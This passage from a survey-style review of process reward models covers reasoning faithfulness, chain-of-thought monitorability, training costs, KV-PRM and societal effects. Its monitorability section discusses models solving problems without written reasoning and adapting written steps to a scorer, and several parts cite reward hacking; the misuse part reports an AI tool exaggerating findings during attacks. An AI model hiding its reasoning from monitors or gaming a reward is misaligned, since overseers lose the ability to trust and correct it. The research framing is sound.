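In *GRACE*, Pham, Le and Luu (2026) distinguish this property, which they call process faithfulness, from context faithfulness, which means that the source documents support each step. Human annotators labeled 2,044 steps in 437 pieces of reasoning about supplied texts. Of the pieces with at least one unsupported step, 49.5% still reached the right answer. This isn't a typical rate, because they deliberately chose cases on which language-model judges disagreed. A PRM trained on such labels could learn to catch invented evidence, but a well-supported step may still have had no influence on the answer.

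### Reasoning that models don't write down

Step scoring becomes less informative if a model can solve the problem without writing out steps. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) reports that several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the institute had expected.

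One of the institute's tests gave models mathematics problems and didn't let them write any working. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems estimated to take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the earlier models had reached only about six minutes. For comparison, AIME gives students three hours for 15 problems, an average of 12 minutes each.

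Models have usually needed written working to solve hard problems because of their architecture. Nearly all frontier models are Transformers, which pass each token through a fixed stack of layers. A model with 60 layers can take a calculation through at most 60 sequential stages before it has to write something down and read it back. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak et al., 2025) argues that any sufficiently long chain of reasoning must therefore pass through the text. A monitor can read that text, though it may not be easy to understand.

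Wang, Low and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, investigated what lets OpenAI's models do more without writing. They found that lower perplexity in the base model, the model before any reinforcement learning, improves this ability, and so do some changes in architecture. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text:

perplexity = exp( −(1/n) · Σ log p_i )

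where p_i is the probability the model gave to the i-th of n tokens before seeing it. A model that gives every correct token a probability of 1/4 has a perplexity of 4, and one that gives them 1/3 has a perplexity of 3. Developers train base models to lower this number, so the ability to reason without writing grows along with a measure they are already trying to improve. draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects further evidence of a strong correlation and urges all the leading developers to publish the relationship for their own models.

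One architectural change is the looped Transformer, which runs the same layers several times for each token. Four passes through 60 layers would allow 240 sequential stages instead of 60. draganover cites a press report that Astra has this design. The Frontier Model Forum recommends that developers prefer architectures that need written text for long reasoning, at least until other methods of inspecting a model give similar insight.

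Abandoning PRMs would not stop this trend, because neither lower perplexity nor a new architecture involves step scores. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI link reinforcement learning to a separate change, in which models become better able to control what their written reasoning contains. They call their measures imperfect proxies, but conclude that written reasoning will become less useful for monitoring as models become more intelligent.

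Results on PRMs from small models may therefore not apply to large ones. Most of the training experiments described earlier used policies with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, which probably depend on their written steps to solve competition problems. A model that can solve the same problems without writing out steps can more easily adapt them to the scorer, because changing them need not change its answer. Even if PRM training kept a small policy's reasoning faithful, researchers would still have to repeat the test on a frontier model.

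### An experiment that would settle the question

Researchers could train copies of one policy on the same problems with different rewards. One copy would learn from final answers, one from a PRM's step scores, and one from both. A fourth would learn from an ORM built from the same language model as the PRM, to separate the effect of scoring steps from the effect of using any learned reward. They would then test each copy's faithfulness without relying on how good its reasoning looks.

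One such test adds a misleading hint to the question. In the cases where the hint changes the answer, researchers count how often the written reasoning mentions it. Suppose the policy trained on final answers mentions the hint in 55% of these cases and the policy trained on step scores in 40%. With 400 cases each, the standard error of the difference is about 3.5 points, so a 15-point gap would clearly show that these two policies differ, while a five-point gap could easily be chance. To attribute the difference to the reward, the researchers would also need several training runs per reward, since two runs with the same reward can turn out differently.

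In another test, the researchers replace 33 with 36 in the working for the pencil problem and let the policy continue. If it answers 12, it used the written step. If it answers 11 without mentioning the error, it either already had the answer or corrected the mistake. Problems that the policy can't solve without writing would help distinguish these explanations. The comparison should also include policies with similar accuracy, because a policy that has become better at mathematics may depend less on its working.

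Several studies have partly tested whether scored reasoning stays readable and honest. Pham and colleagues added a reward for context-faithful steps to reinforcement learning, which improved both accuracy and the reliability of the reasoning. They measured whether the source documents supported the steps, so the policy could have scored better without becoming more open about how it reached its answers. Ye and colleagues used a PRM to filter training samples and checked the results for flawed reasoning, which also tests correctness.

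*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) comes closer to the right measurements. It trains models so that the information needed for the answer passes through the written reasoning instead of going straight from the question to the answer. This made shortcuts and reward hacking more visible in the text on arithmetic with hints, code repair with exploitable rewards, and mathematics problems. Because the training targets the connection between reasoning and answer, the result doesn't show what rewarding correct steps would do. However, researchers could use the same tasks to test a PRM-trained policy.

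*Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution* (2026) found a conflict between faithfulness and correctness. Its method, REMUL, trains a "speaker" model to write reasoning that other models can follow. When the team rewarded Qwen3-14B for both, the combined reward rose more slowly than the reward did in training for faithfulness alone, and the correctness part stopped improving. Training on problems from the same domain as the test improved accuracy but didn't necessarily improve faithfulness.

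The REMUL paper also counts phrases such as "wait" and "hold on", and treats too many of them as a possible sign of unfaithful reasoning. This count would be a poor measure of whether PRM training makes reasoning more faithful, because the training could make these phrases rarer even if the policy only learned to leave out its false starts.

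## What step scoring contributes to cheaper reasoning

The price of a fixed level of language model reasoning has been falling by a factor of roughly 5 to 10 a year, and PRMs probably account for little of the decline. Studies of the trend attribute it to other causes, and DeepSeek-R1, a well-known low-cost reasoning model, learned to reason without step scores. The case for PRMs is stronger where a small model uses them to search for answers, but the search takes a lot of computation.

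### Why prices have fallen

*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) estimated how fast the cost of reaching a given benchmark score fell between April 2024 and November 2025. It calculated each model's cost by multiplying the number of tokens the model used on the benchmark by the lowest available price per token. It left out models that an earlier model had beaten on both score and cost.

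To separate the causes, they looked at open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Competition keeps the prices of these models close to the cost of the hardware, so if prices in general fall faster than open-weight prices, the difference probably reflects growing competition elsewhere. They also divided out the fall in hardware prices, about 30% a year, and attributed the rest to better algorithms. The table gives the yearly factors implied by their estimates for GPQA-Diamond and for a set of practice problems for AIME. The three causes multiply to give the total:

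| Cause | GPQA-Diamond | Practice AIME |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms | 3.2 | 3.3 |
| Hardware | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Competition | 1.2 | 2.5 |
| Total fall in price | 5.3 | 11.7 |

The split is rough, since the 90% confidence interval for the AIME total runs from 5.3 to 25.9. Any contribution from PRMs would be part of the threefold gain from algorithms. That gain also includes better training data, mixture-of-experts designs (which use only part of the model for each token) and distillation (training a small model on a larger one's outputs). Gundlach and colleagues don't estimate the PRMs' share. Their prices are for one run of a model per question, so they exclude any savings from using a PRM to choose among several solutions. Step scores could therefore have lowered these prices mainly by improving models during training.

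Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) also estimates the fall in cost at very roughly 5 to 10 times a year. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to reach 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. The newer model costs more per token, so the total cost fell by a factor of about 3, equivalent to about 5 over a full year. The article attributes the fall to distillation, more efficient serving, shorter reasoning and cheaper hardware, and doesn't mention PRMs. It also cautions that benchmarks may overstate the abilities of distilled models, which tend to be more brittle.

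Epoch AI's earlier *AI inference price trends* estimated that the price per token fell by a factor of 9 to 900 per year, depending on the level of performance. That measure doesn't account for reasoning models writing many more tokens.

Other recent sources point to competition and hardware. IMD's *AI keeps getting cheaper your bill keeps going up*, a business-school commentary, attributes the price cuts to competition from open-weight models, increasingly Chinese ones. This explanation fits the AIME column better than the GPQA column. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year while computing capacity grew 2.6 times, so each unit of computing power supported about 1.8 times as much agent work.

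The best available model, however, has become more expensive to use. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the top scorer on a benchmark rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, because new records require larger models and longer reasoning. If each token costs a tenth as much but a better score requires 100 times as many tokens, the total cost rises tenfold.

### DeepSeek-R1's rewards

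The Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025, and *Nature* published the work that September. DeepSeek first used GRPO to train a version called R1-Zero on mathematics, programming and logic problems. The reward gave equal weight to correct answers and to following the required format. During training, R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

DeepSeek-AI (2025) trained *DeepSeek-R1* on reasoning tasks without learned rewards for either outcomes or reasoning steps. The developers found that policies tended to hack such rewards in large-scale training, and retraining the reward model would have taken substantial computation and complicated the process. They did use learned rewards for helpfulness and safety, but limited the preference-based rewards to the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 training steps because longer training risked reward hacking.

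The supplement to the *Nature* paper *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* lists PRMs among the team's unsuccessful attempts. The team found it hard to define a step in general reasoning. Judging whether a step was right was also hard, because automatic labels may be poor and human labelling doesn't scale. They also argued that a PRM inevitably leads to reward hacking and needs retraining. They considered PRMs good at ranking finished solutions and helpful in guided search, but concluded that in large-scale training the benefits were small compared with the extra computation.

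DeepSeek-R1's developers give no accuracy or cost figures for these attempts, and they caution that the failures don't show that PRMs can't work. *ScalePRM* later got better results from a PRM than from verifiable rewards, though with a much smaller policy. DeepSeek-R1 therefore shows that a company can build a strong reasoning model without a PRM, but not that a PRM would have made the model worse.

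DeepSeek had another reason to avoid extra models. GRPO doesn't need the value model that Proximal Policy Optimization, an older training method, uses to predict the final reward from a partial solution. That model is about as large as the policy. DeepSeek argues that this prediction is especially difficult in long reasoning, because the policy may later revise what it has written. The same objection applies to PRMs trained on Monte Carlo labels.

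Developers other than DeepSeek also chose verifiable rewards. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists them as one reason reinforcement learning became central to reasoning models from 2024 to 2026, including OpenAI's o1 and Kimi k1.5.

### What the $294,000 covers

The official training cost of DeepSeek-R1 is $294,000, based on 147,000 hours of Nvidia H800 chip time at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. Of that, $202,000 went to R1-Zero, $82,000 to R1 itself, and $10,000 to creating supervised training data.

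The $294,000 is the price of the final runs. It excludes salaries, the failed attempts with PRMs, preparatory experiments with a 30-billion-parameter model on other chips, and the base model, which DeepSeek had already trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. It therefore can't show how much DeepSeek saved by abandoning PRMs.

### Distillation

DeepSeek also used 800,000 samples generated with R1 to train smaller Qwen and Llama models by imitation, without reinforcement learning. The table shows accuracy in percent. The last Qwen model learned by reinforcement learning instead of distillation:

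| Model | AIME 2024, one attempt | AIME 2024, majority vote of 64 | MATH-500, one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.3 | 13.4 | 74.6 |
| Distilled Qwen, 1.5 billion parameters | 28.9 | 52.7 | 83.9 |
| Distilled Qwen, 7 billion | 55.5 | 83.3 | 92.8 |
| Distilled Qwen, 32 billion | 72.6 | 83.3 | 94.3 |
| Qwen with reinforcement learning, 32 billion | 47.0 | 60.0 | 91.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79.8 | 86.7 | 97.3 |

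Of the two 32-billion-parameter models, the one trained to imitate R1 performed far better than the one trained with more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning, and its training took far less computation. The developers say that going beyond the current limits may still require stronger base models and larger-scale reinforcement learning, since a small model can only imitate reasoning that a larger one has already learned.

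According to Epoch AI, distillation is one of the main causes of falling prices, and in this case it worked with a teacher whose reasoning training never used a PRM. A PRM could still help by removing solutions with bad reasoning before the small model trains on them, much as PROF does in reinforcement learning.

DeepSeek reports that its distilled 8-billion-parameter Llama model solved 89.1% of MATH-500. The model solved 54% in Dontsov and colleagues' test, so their setup probably cut the model's reasoning short.

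Smaller models continue to catch up. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that the smaller V4 model, at maximum reasoning effort, beat the previous best open model on programming and mathematics.

### The cost of labels and training

A developer labels the training data once, so the labelling compute per use falls as the PRM is used more. Suppose a solution has ten steps of 200 tokens each, and Monte Carlo labelling writes eight continuations from every step. If each continuation finishes the remaining steps at the same length, labelling the solution takes 72,000 tokens, 36 times the solution's length. Labelling 860,000 such solutions, the number in Zhang and colleagues' comparison, would take about 62 billion tokens. If the PRM saved 10,000 tokens per question, it would have to handle about 6 million questions to save as many tokens as the labelling used.

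That is feasible for a large service but not for most research groups. Newer methods make labels much less of an obstacle. TIPS, for example, needed only 3,200 solutions with outcome labels.

Using a PRM as a training reward also adds computation, because the PRM has to score everything the policy generates. R1-Zero's training ran for 10,400 steps with 512 solutions per step, or about 5.3 million solutions in total, some of them tens of thousands of tokens long.

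A PRM can also shorten training. PURE matched the accuracy of verifiable rewards in about 30% as many steps. The same reduction would have saved about $140,000 of R1-Zero's $202,000 training cost, minus the cost of scoring. This is an optimistic guess because PURE's result comes from a model with 7 billion parameters. Training is a one-time cost, though, so a PRM that improved the policy would lower the price of every later answer.

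### The cost of checking answers

Scoring at answer time takes extra compute for every question. Suppose a model writes eight solutions of 2,000 tokens each, or 16,000 tokens in total. If a generative checker writes ten checks of 1,500 tokens for each solution, that adds 120,000 tokens. The model could instead use those 136,000 tokens to write 68 solutions, and a majority vote among them might do better than checking eight.

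Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *When To Solve, When To Verify*, tested this trade-off. If S is the number of solutions, V the number of checks per solution, and λ the length of a check divided by the length of a solution, the cost is

C = S(1 + λV)

where a cost of 1 is one solution. In the example, λ is 0.75, so the cost is 8 × (1 + 7.5) = 68. The formula assumes that the same model writes the solutions and the checks, and it counts only the tokens written.

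Earlier work usually compared checking solutions with majority voting at the same number of solutions, which favors checking because it ignores the computation used for the checks. With 32 checks per solution, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters needed only a quarter as many solutions to match a majority vote. But its checks could be twice as long as its solutions, so each checked solution took as much computation as 65 unchecked ones. Matching the vote therefore took about 16 times as much computation, and still took 8 times as much when the number of checks was varied.

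The table gives the results for several models. Both columns of multiples are relative to the computation at which majority voting reached its best accuracy:

| Model | Test | Computation to match the vote | Gain over the vote | Computation for that gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8 billion | MATH | 8× | 3.8% | 128× |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | MATH | 64× | 5.4% | 512× |
| Llama, 70 billion | MATH | 4× | 1.7% | 64× |
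| Llama, 8 billion | AIME 2024 | 16× | Almost double | 256× |
| QwQ, 32 billion | AIME 2025 | 4× | 2.5% | 16× |

The MATH tests used only 128 problems, so the smallest gains amount to a few problems at most. The finding that voting beat checking at low budgets is more reliable, because it held for every model. Checking had an advantage only after voting stopped improving, at around 128 solutions. It helped most on hard problems, where a right answer may be too rare to win a vote.

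Better checkers would strengthen the case for using computation on checks. A Llama model trained to check solutions needed up to 16 times less computation than the same model with only a prompt. Singhi and colleagues also found that as the available computation grows, the number of solutions should grow faster than the number of checks. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the best use of 16 times the computation would be to generate about 5 times as many solutions and check each one about 3 times as often.

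These checks gave one verdict on a whole solution, although they often went through its steps first. Lee and colleagues' timings showed that a generative PRM has the same problem. Written checks could become worthwhile for the hardest tasks as budgets for those tasks rise, but for everyday questions they are more likely to raise the price of an answer than to lower it.

### KV-PRM

A discriminative PRM generates no text, but it has to process the solutions. Processing each of the eight finished 2,000-token solutions once takes 16,000 tokens. In guided search, the PRM may have to score every step. If it starts from the beginning each time, it processes 200 tokens, then 400, and so on up to 2,000, for a total of 88,000 tokens across eight ten-step solutions.

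Kuang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *KV-PRM*, avoid this rereading. When a language model writes, it stores numbers known as keys and values for every token at every layer, so that it can refer back to earlier text without processing it again. KV-PRM uses this store, the KV cache, to score the solution:

1. The language model writes as usual and builds up its KV cache.
2. The system adds a single token, "?", and switches on a small set of extra weights trained for scoring.
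3. The model processes the "?" using the stored keys and values.
4. The score is the probability of "+" as the next token, compared with "-".

In the example above, 80 calls to the PRM would process 80 new tokens instead of 88,000. For a text of L tokens, the computation per call grows with L instead of L². At about 5,000 tokens, scoring takes roughly 5,000 times fewer arithmetic operations. The measured speed-up is only 15 to 37 times, partly because a chip can process many tokens in parallel. With an 8-billion-parameter model and 4,096 tokens, a call took 4.6 milliseconds instead of 172.

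The reduction in total computation is smaller still. Kuang and colleagues estimate that an ordinary PRM as large as the policy roughly doubles the computation of the whole system. Even if scoring took no computation, the total would only halve, because the policy still has to generate all the candidates. The comparison also assumes a PRM that reprocesses everything at each call. A PRM that kept its own cache would process only the new tokens, but would need more memory.

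The model computes the KV cache from the text, including in KV-PRM's own training, so the cache can't contain evidence about correctness that the same model couldn't work out by rereading the text. The paper argues that the cache contains more information than the text, but its advantage is that the model has already processed the text.

KV-PRM also needs access to the cache, which users of commercial models usually don't have, and it works best when the scorer and the policy share an architecture. An adapter let it score models from other families, but average accuracy in search was 2.1 to 4.6 points lower than with a matching scorer.

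### Small models with guided search

*Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* argued in 2024 that extra computation at answer time can be more effective than a larger model, depending on the difficulty of the problem. Kuang and colleagues' results provide a more recent test. Their systems split each problem among several copies of a model, such as a planner and a solver, and the PRM scored each copy's contribution as one step. The table shows accuracy on MATH for two Qwen3 models:

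| Method | 4 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 54.2 | 56.7 |
| Majority vote of 40 | 59.2 | 60.6 |
| Tree search guided by the model's own probabilities | 63.9 | 61.9 |
| Tree search with an ordinary PRM | 66.0 | 68.9 |
| Tree search with KV-PRM | 67.2 | 69.6 |

With KV-PRM, the smaller model beat the larger one's majority vote by more than six points. Because the smaller model is half the size, a search that wrote the equivalent of 50 full solutions would take about five-eighths as much computation as that vote, but about 25 times as much as a single attempt by the larger model.

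The PRM also accounts for only part of the improvement over a single attempt. Search guided by the model's own token probabilities, which needs no labels or extra training, produced three-quarters of that improvement for the smaller model but only about 40% for the larger one, so the PRM mattered more for the larger model. When KV-PRM weighted votes among finished solutions instead of guiding a search, it was hardly better than a plain majority vote.

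Kuang and colleagues switched off the models' thinking mode, so these scores don't show what the models can do with long reasoning. DeepSeek's distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model solved 83.9% of MATH-500 in a single attempt, well above either Qwen3 model's score with guided search. The comparison is rough because the test sets and answer checks differ and the distilled model writes much longer solutions. Still, it suggests that teaching a small model to reason at length can achieve more than guiding one that hasn't learned to.

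## What cheaper reasoning changes in society

PRM researchers predict several effects on society, but wider access is the only one with much evidence linking it to PRMs, and most of that evidence is about people who train them. Energy use and misuse depend on the price and quality of AI reasoning, regardless of whether PRMs made it cheaper. The employment changes that economists have measured began before the first reasoning models and are effects of AI in general. Written reasoning steps can also lead people to trust wrong answers, with or without PRMs, though PRMs could reduce or worsen this problem.

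### Impact statements in PRM papers

Machine-learning conferences ask researchers to consider the consequences of their work. In its checklist, the NeurIPS conference asks them to consider harm from technology that works as intended, from technology that gives wrong results, and from deliberate misuse.

Bao, Ip and colleagues (2026) address the second kind in *SPRM*. Their method trains a PRM from final answers alone. A small model learns to predict from all the steps whether the answer is right, and the method then divides that prediction among the steps according to each step's contribution. In the checklist, they name persuasive errors as a possible harm and state that their conclusion discusses this harm, but the conclusion doesn't mention it.

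The table compares their statement with those in five papers discussed earlier:

| Paper | Benefits named | Harms named |
|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues (FreePRM) | Wider access, and more transparency and trust in areas such as tutoring and medical diagnosis | None |
| Zheng and colleagues (CoLD) | Fairer automated evaluation, less reward hacking, less computation and carbon | Deceptive logic and malicious code |
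| Bao and colleagues (SPRM) | Less dependence on costly external judges | Persuasive errors |
| Kuang and colleagues (KV-PRM) | Less computation | None ("not applicable") |
| Fan and colleagues (TIPS) | None in the ethics statement | None foreseen |
| Tiwari and colleagues (*Reward Under Attack*) | Progress in machine learning | None highlighted |

The claims about efficiency have the best support, because the papers report how much data or computation their methods need. The claims about trust have much less evidence. Sun and colleagues expect FreePRM to make AI decisions more transparent in tutoring and medicine, but they tested it only on mathematics, and it gives a score without explaining it.

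One of the FreePRM paper's examples shows how a tutor could use step scores. A solution miscalculates 6 × 720 × 120 × 6 as 3,104,400 instead of 3,110,400. FreePRM scores the two sound steps before this at 0.97 and 0.99 and the wrong one at 0.11, so a student would know where to look. But on ProcessBench's grade-school problems, FreePRM found the first error in 63.8% of flawed solutions and wrongly flagged 11.4% of sound ones. On Omni-MATH, it found only 27.7% of first errors. A tutoring program that marked every unflagged step as correct would approve a lot of mistakes.

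Zheng and colleagues use "fairer" narrowly, to mean that two equally correct steps should get similar scores even if one is longer. They don't test whether the scores treat different groups of people fairly. They also didn't measure energy, so their claim about carbon is based on the length of solutions.

None of the six papers tests a harm to the public. Tiwari and colleagues come closest by showing that a policy can earn high scores for fluent reasoning that is almost always wrong, the danger Bao and colleagues name. Yet for their impact statement, Tiwari and colleagues use a stock sentence offered by the ICML conference, stating that no consequence needs highlighting. More usefully, they advise developers to test a PRM before deployment by training a policy against it, and to combine step scores with checks on the outcome.

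Kuang and colleagues answered "not applicable" because they consider KV-PRM infrastructure that introduces no new capability with a direct negative impact. That answer leaves out how people use the savings. If scoring takes less compute, an operator can run the same search with less energy or run a larger one.

### Access

With methods such as FreePRM, SPRM and TIPS, a small research group can now train a good step checker without human annotators or billions of generated tokens. Sun and colleagues ran their experiments on two Nvidia A40 chips, and Bao and colleagues used two L20 chips. FreePRM reached an F1 of 49.1 on ProcessBench with a fifth of its training data and 53.0 with all of it, although it scored lower than both with amounts in between.

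The same approach can work for programming. Bao and colleagues trained SPRM on 4,697 programs, counting a program as correct only if it passed every test. On 134 problems from LiveCodeBench, SPRM chose a working program from 32 candidates 52.1% of the time. A model trained on the same data, but with each program's result copied to all its steps, did so 48.6% of the time, a difference of about five problems.

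FreePRM, SPRM and the main versions of TIPS and KV-PRM all build on Qwen models, which Alibaba trained at its own expense and then published. The low cost of a PRM therefore depends on a few companies continuing to release capable open-weight models. If Alibaba kept its next small model private, an academic group with two chips could not train a replacement.

Cheaper reasoning in general and the release of open weights give the wider public access to strong reasoning models. Not everyone can run an open-weight model, though. DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion parameters, so at one byte per parameter its weights take up 671 gigabytes, more than the 640 gigabytes that eight 80-gigabyte chips can hold. The distilled version with 7 billion parameters takes about 14 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, which fits on a good gaming graphics card.

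People who can't run the largest models can rent them from companies that do, but they give up some control. A hospital that sends records to a hosting company, for example, has to trust that company with them.

The strongest models are still closed, and open-weight models remain somewhat behind them. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models on Artificial Analysis's Progress Index on December 3, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026). The best model has been getting more expensive to use, so access to it increasingly depends on money.

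### Energy

Lower energy use per answer saves energy overall only if people don't respond by asking for many more answers, or much longer ones. The total is

energy = questions × tokens per question × energy per token

Extra use can cancel out some or all of an expected saving, which economists call the rebound effect. If the extra use is larger than the saving, total consumption rises.

Google has published one of the few measurements of energy use from a working AI service. In *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*, Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that the median text prompt in the Gemini app used 0.24 watt-hours in May 2025, including cooling and idle machines as well as the AI chips. The energy used by the median prompt had fallen 33-fold in a year.

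Suppose a service answers a billion questions a day at 0.24 watt-hours each. It uses 240 megawatt-hours a day. The other numbers in this example are invented:

| Situation | Energy per token | Tokens per question | Questions a day | Total a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1 | 1 | 1 billion | 240 MWh |
| More efficient, same use | 0.2 | 1 | 1 billion | 48 MWh |
| More efficient, longer answers | 0.2 | 10 | 1 billion | 480 MWh |
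| More efficient, longer answers and more questions | 0.2 | 10 | 3 billion | 1,440 MWh |

Each token now takes a fifth of the energy, but the service uses six times as much energy as before. It would save energy only if the number of questions multiplied by the number of tokens per question grew less than fivefold.

A tenfold increase in tokens is realistic when switching to a reasoning model. Dauner and Socher (2025), in *Energy costs of communicating with AI*, tested 14 open models on 1,000 questions. The reasoning models averaged 543.5 thinking tokens per question, while models that answered concisely averaged 37.7 tokens in total. The highest-emitting models caused up to 50 times the emissions of the lowest-emitting ones, partly because the models differed in size.

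This is also why Google's median can be misleading. If 90% of prompts used 0.24 watt-hours and the other 10% used 50 times as much, the median would still be 0.24, but the average would be about 1.4. The paper doesn't give the number of prompts Google serves, so we can't tell whether total energy use rose while the median fell.

However, Epoch AI's comparison of o4-mini and GPT-5.2 showed that models have been using fewer tokens to reach a given score. Longer answers therefore partly reflect a choice to attempt harder problems, and an operator could use short answers for easy questions.

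In Epoch AI's figures, computing capacity grew 2.6 times in a year even though each unit of it supported more agent work. This is consistent with a rebound effect, in which greater efficiency leads to more total use, but capacity might have grown just as fast without the efficiency gain. Energy use may have grown less than capacity because newer chips do more work per unit of electricity.

PRMs have a small and uncertain part in this. The solutions CoLD chose from Qwen3-Next-80B averaged 755 tokens instead of 1,051, which saves reading time but hardly any electricity, because in best-of-N the language model has already written all the candidates. Zheng and colleagues' reinforcement learning test is more relevant because the trained policy itself wrote shorter solutions. Even if that cut every answer by 28%, as with Qwen3-Next, a 39% rise in questions would cancel the saving.

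Scoring that takes little computation also makes wasteful searches practical. Kuang and colleagues used KV-PRM to weight votes among solutions from an 8-billion-parameter model. Increasing the number of solutions from 10 to 200 raised accuracy on MATH by only 0.6 points, from 60.5% to 61.1%. Scoring took almost no computation, but writing 200 solutions took about 20 times as much as writing 10. An operator who tracked only the computation used for scoring would miss most of the energy use.

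Higher energy use is a risk of cheaper reasoning in general, not only of process reward models (PRMs). A PRM saves energy if it allows a smaller model or a shorter answer, but increases energy use if it leads people to generate dozens of candidates for an easy question.

### Misuse

Zheng and colleagues worry that someone could use better reward models to train a model for deception or malicious code. That could happen, but much of the danger exists without PRMs. A person writing an attack can often test it by running the code instead of having a model score the steps. A PRM would matter more for tasks that have no such test.

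A model's price and ability both affect how many people can misuse it. If an attempt costs $2 and one in 50 succeeds, a success costs $100 on average. A tenfold fall in price would reduce that to $10. If the price stayed at $2 but a better model succeeded once in ten attempts, a success would cost $20. Neither calculation includes the skill needed to set up the attack, which may be the larger barrier for most people. A capable model lowers that barrier too.

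Papers on efficient reasoning often ignore its effects on society. *Low-Rank Hierarchical Merging for Efficient Long-to-Short Reasoning* (2026) makes reasoning models cheaper to run without using a PRM. Its checklist is marked "No" for whether the paper discusses both positive and negative effects. The checklist does mention that cheaper reasoning could lower the barrier to producing deceptive or harmful content, and it includes a recommendation to add a section on the subject.

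*Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) describes attackers who used Claude Code, a tool built on a leading closed model, against about 30 organizations. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80–90% of the work, and reported that a small number of the attacks succeeded. The model also exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented login details, so the attackers had to check its results. The case shows that AI can replace much of the labor in an attack. It is weaker evidence of what amateurs could do, because Anthropic attributed the campaign to a state-sponsored group.

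Anthropic could detect the activity and close the accounts because the attackers used its service. The developer of an open-weight model can't do this once people have downloaded the model, so the developer has to act before release.

Moonshot tried to reduce Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking ability by removing cyberattack material from its training data, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (The Next Web, October 2026). The model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%. Its predecessor had scored 33%, so the removal reversed about a sixth of the gain. Moonshot published the weights on November 4, which allowed anyone with enough hardware to train the model further.

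Removing data can work better for other dangers. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) filtered text about biological threats from the training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models lacked the knowledge and resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training meant to restore it, but they could still use dangerous information if someone supplied it in the prompt. Hacking ability is probably harder to remove because it draws on ordinary programming and reasoning, which Moonshot wanted to keep. That would explain why the score stayed so high.

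Zheng and colleagues leave safeguards to whoever deploys the final system. That's reasonable when a company runs the model and can monitor its use. But with an open-weight model, thousands of people may deploy their own copies, and some will have no interest in safeguards.

Cheaper reasoning also helps defenders, who can search their own code for weaknesses before anyone else does. They have the advantage of full access to the code and permission to test it. But they also have to fix what they find and persuade users to install the fix, while an attacker needs only one weakness that remains open. Lower prices therefore don't always favor the same side. A large company can benefit from them faster than a small hospital with old software.

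### Work

Revelio Labs (October 2026), in *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, found that call center employment worldwide was 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. The decline started in rich countries and coincided with the spread of AI chatbots. In the middle-income countries in the study, half of the workers who left went to other jobs in customer service, sales or offices, usually for less pay.

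The Philippines, one of the industry's largest centers, appears to contradict this. The industry association there reports that about 60,000 workers were added in 2025 (*AI was supposed to kill this industry. So why is it still growing?*, The Straits Times, November 2026). Both can be true, because companies may be moving work from rich countries to the Philippines while reducing the total. The Philippine figure also covers business process firms, which do accounting and other office work as well as answering calls, and the association has an interest in showing growth.

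The global decline coincides with the spread of AI chatbots, but weaker demand or ordinary automation, such as better websites, could also explain it. A chatbot also doesn't need much reasoning to reset a password or track a parcel, so call-center losses are an effect of AI in general. Cheaper reasoning probably matters more for the complicated calls that people still handle.

If cheaper reasoning were displacing workers, employment should fall in jobs that consist mostly of analysis. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) studied American payroll records in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*. In the August 2025 version, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed ones, after accounting for shocks that affected whole companies. Employment of software developers in that age group was nearly 20% below its late 2022 peak. Older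 workers in the same occupations did not see a similar fall.

One explanation is that AI replaces textbook knowledge more easily than experience, and textbook knowledge is most of what a new graduate has to offer. But the decline among young developers started well before OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, in September 2024, so cheaper reasoning can't have caused the early part. Technology companies had also hired heavily during the pandemic, and higher interest rates later gave them a reason to stop. Comparing workers within the same company removes some of these influences, but junior developers may still be the first to suffer when a company cuts back.

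Humlum and Vestergaard (2025), in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI to official records. Chatbot use was widespread, but its average effect on earnings and hours was close to zero. The study mostly compares employed people, so it could miss graduates whom nobody hired. Its data also came from 2023 and 2024, before agents could complete long software tasks.

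No study separates the contribution of PRMs, and it is hard to see how one could. An employer judges a system by whether it does the job at an acceptable price, regardless of whether its developer trained it with step scores or final answers.

### Reliance on written reasoning

People are more likely to believe a wrong answer that comes with six tidy steps than one with no explanation, because the steps make it look as if someone has already checked it. This applies to any AI system that explains itself, but cheaper reasoning makes such explanations much more common.

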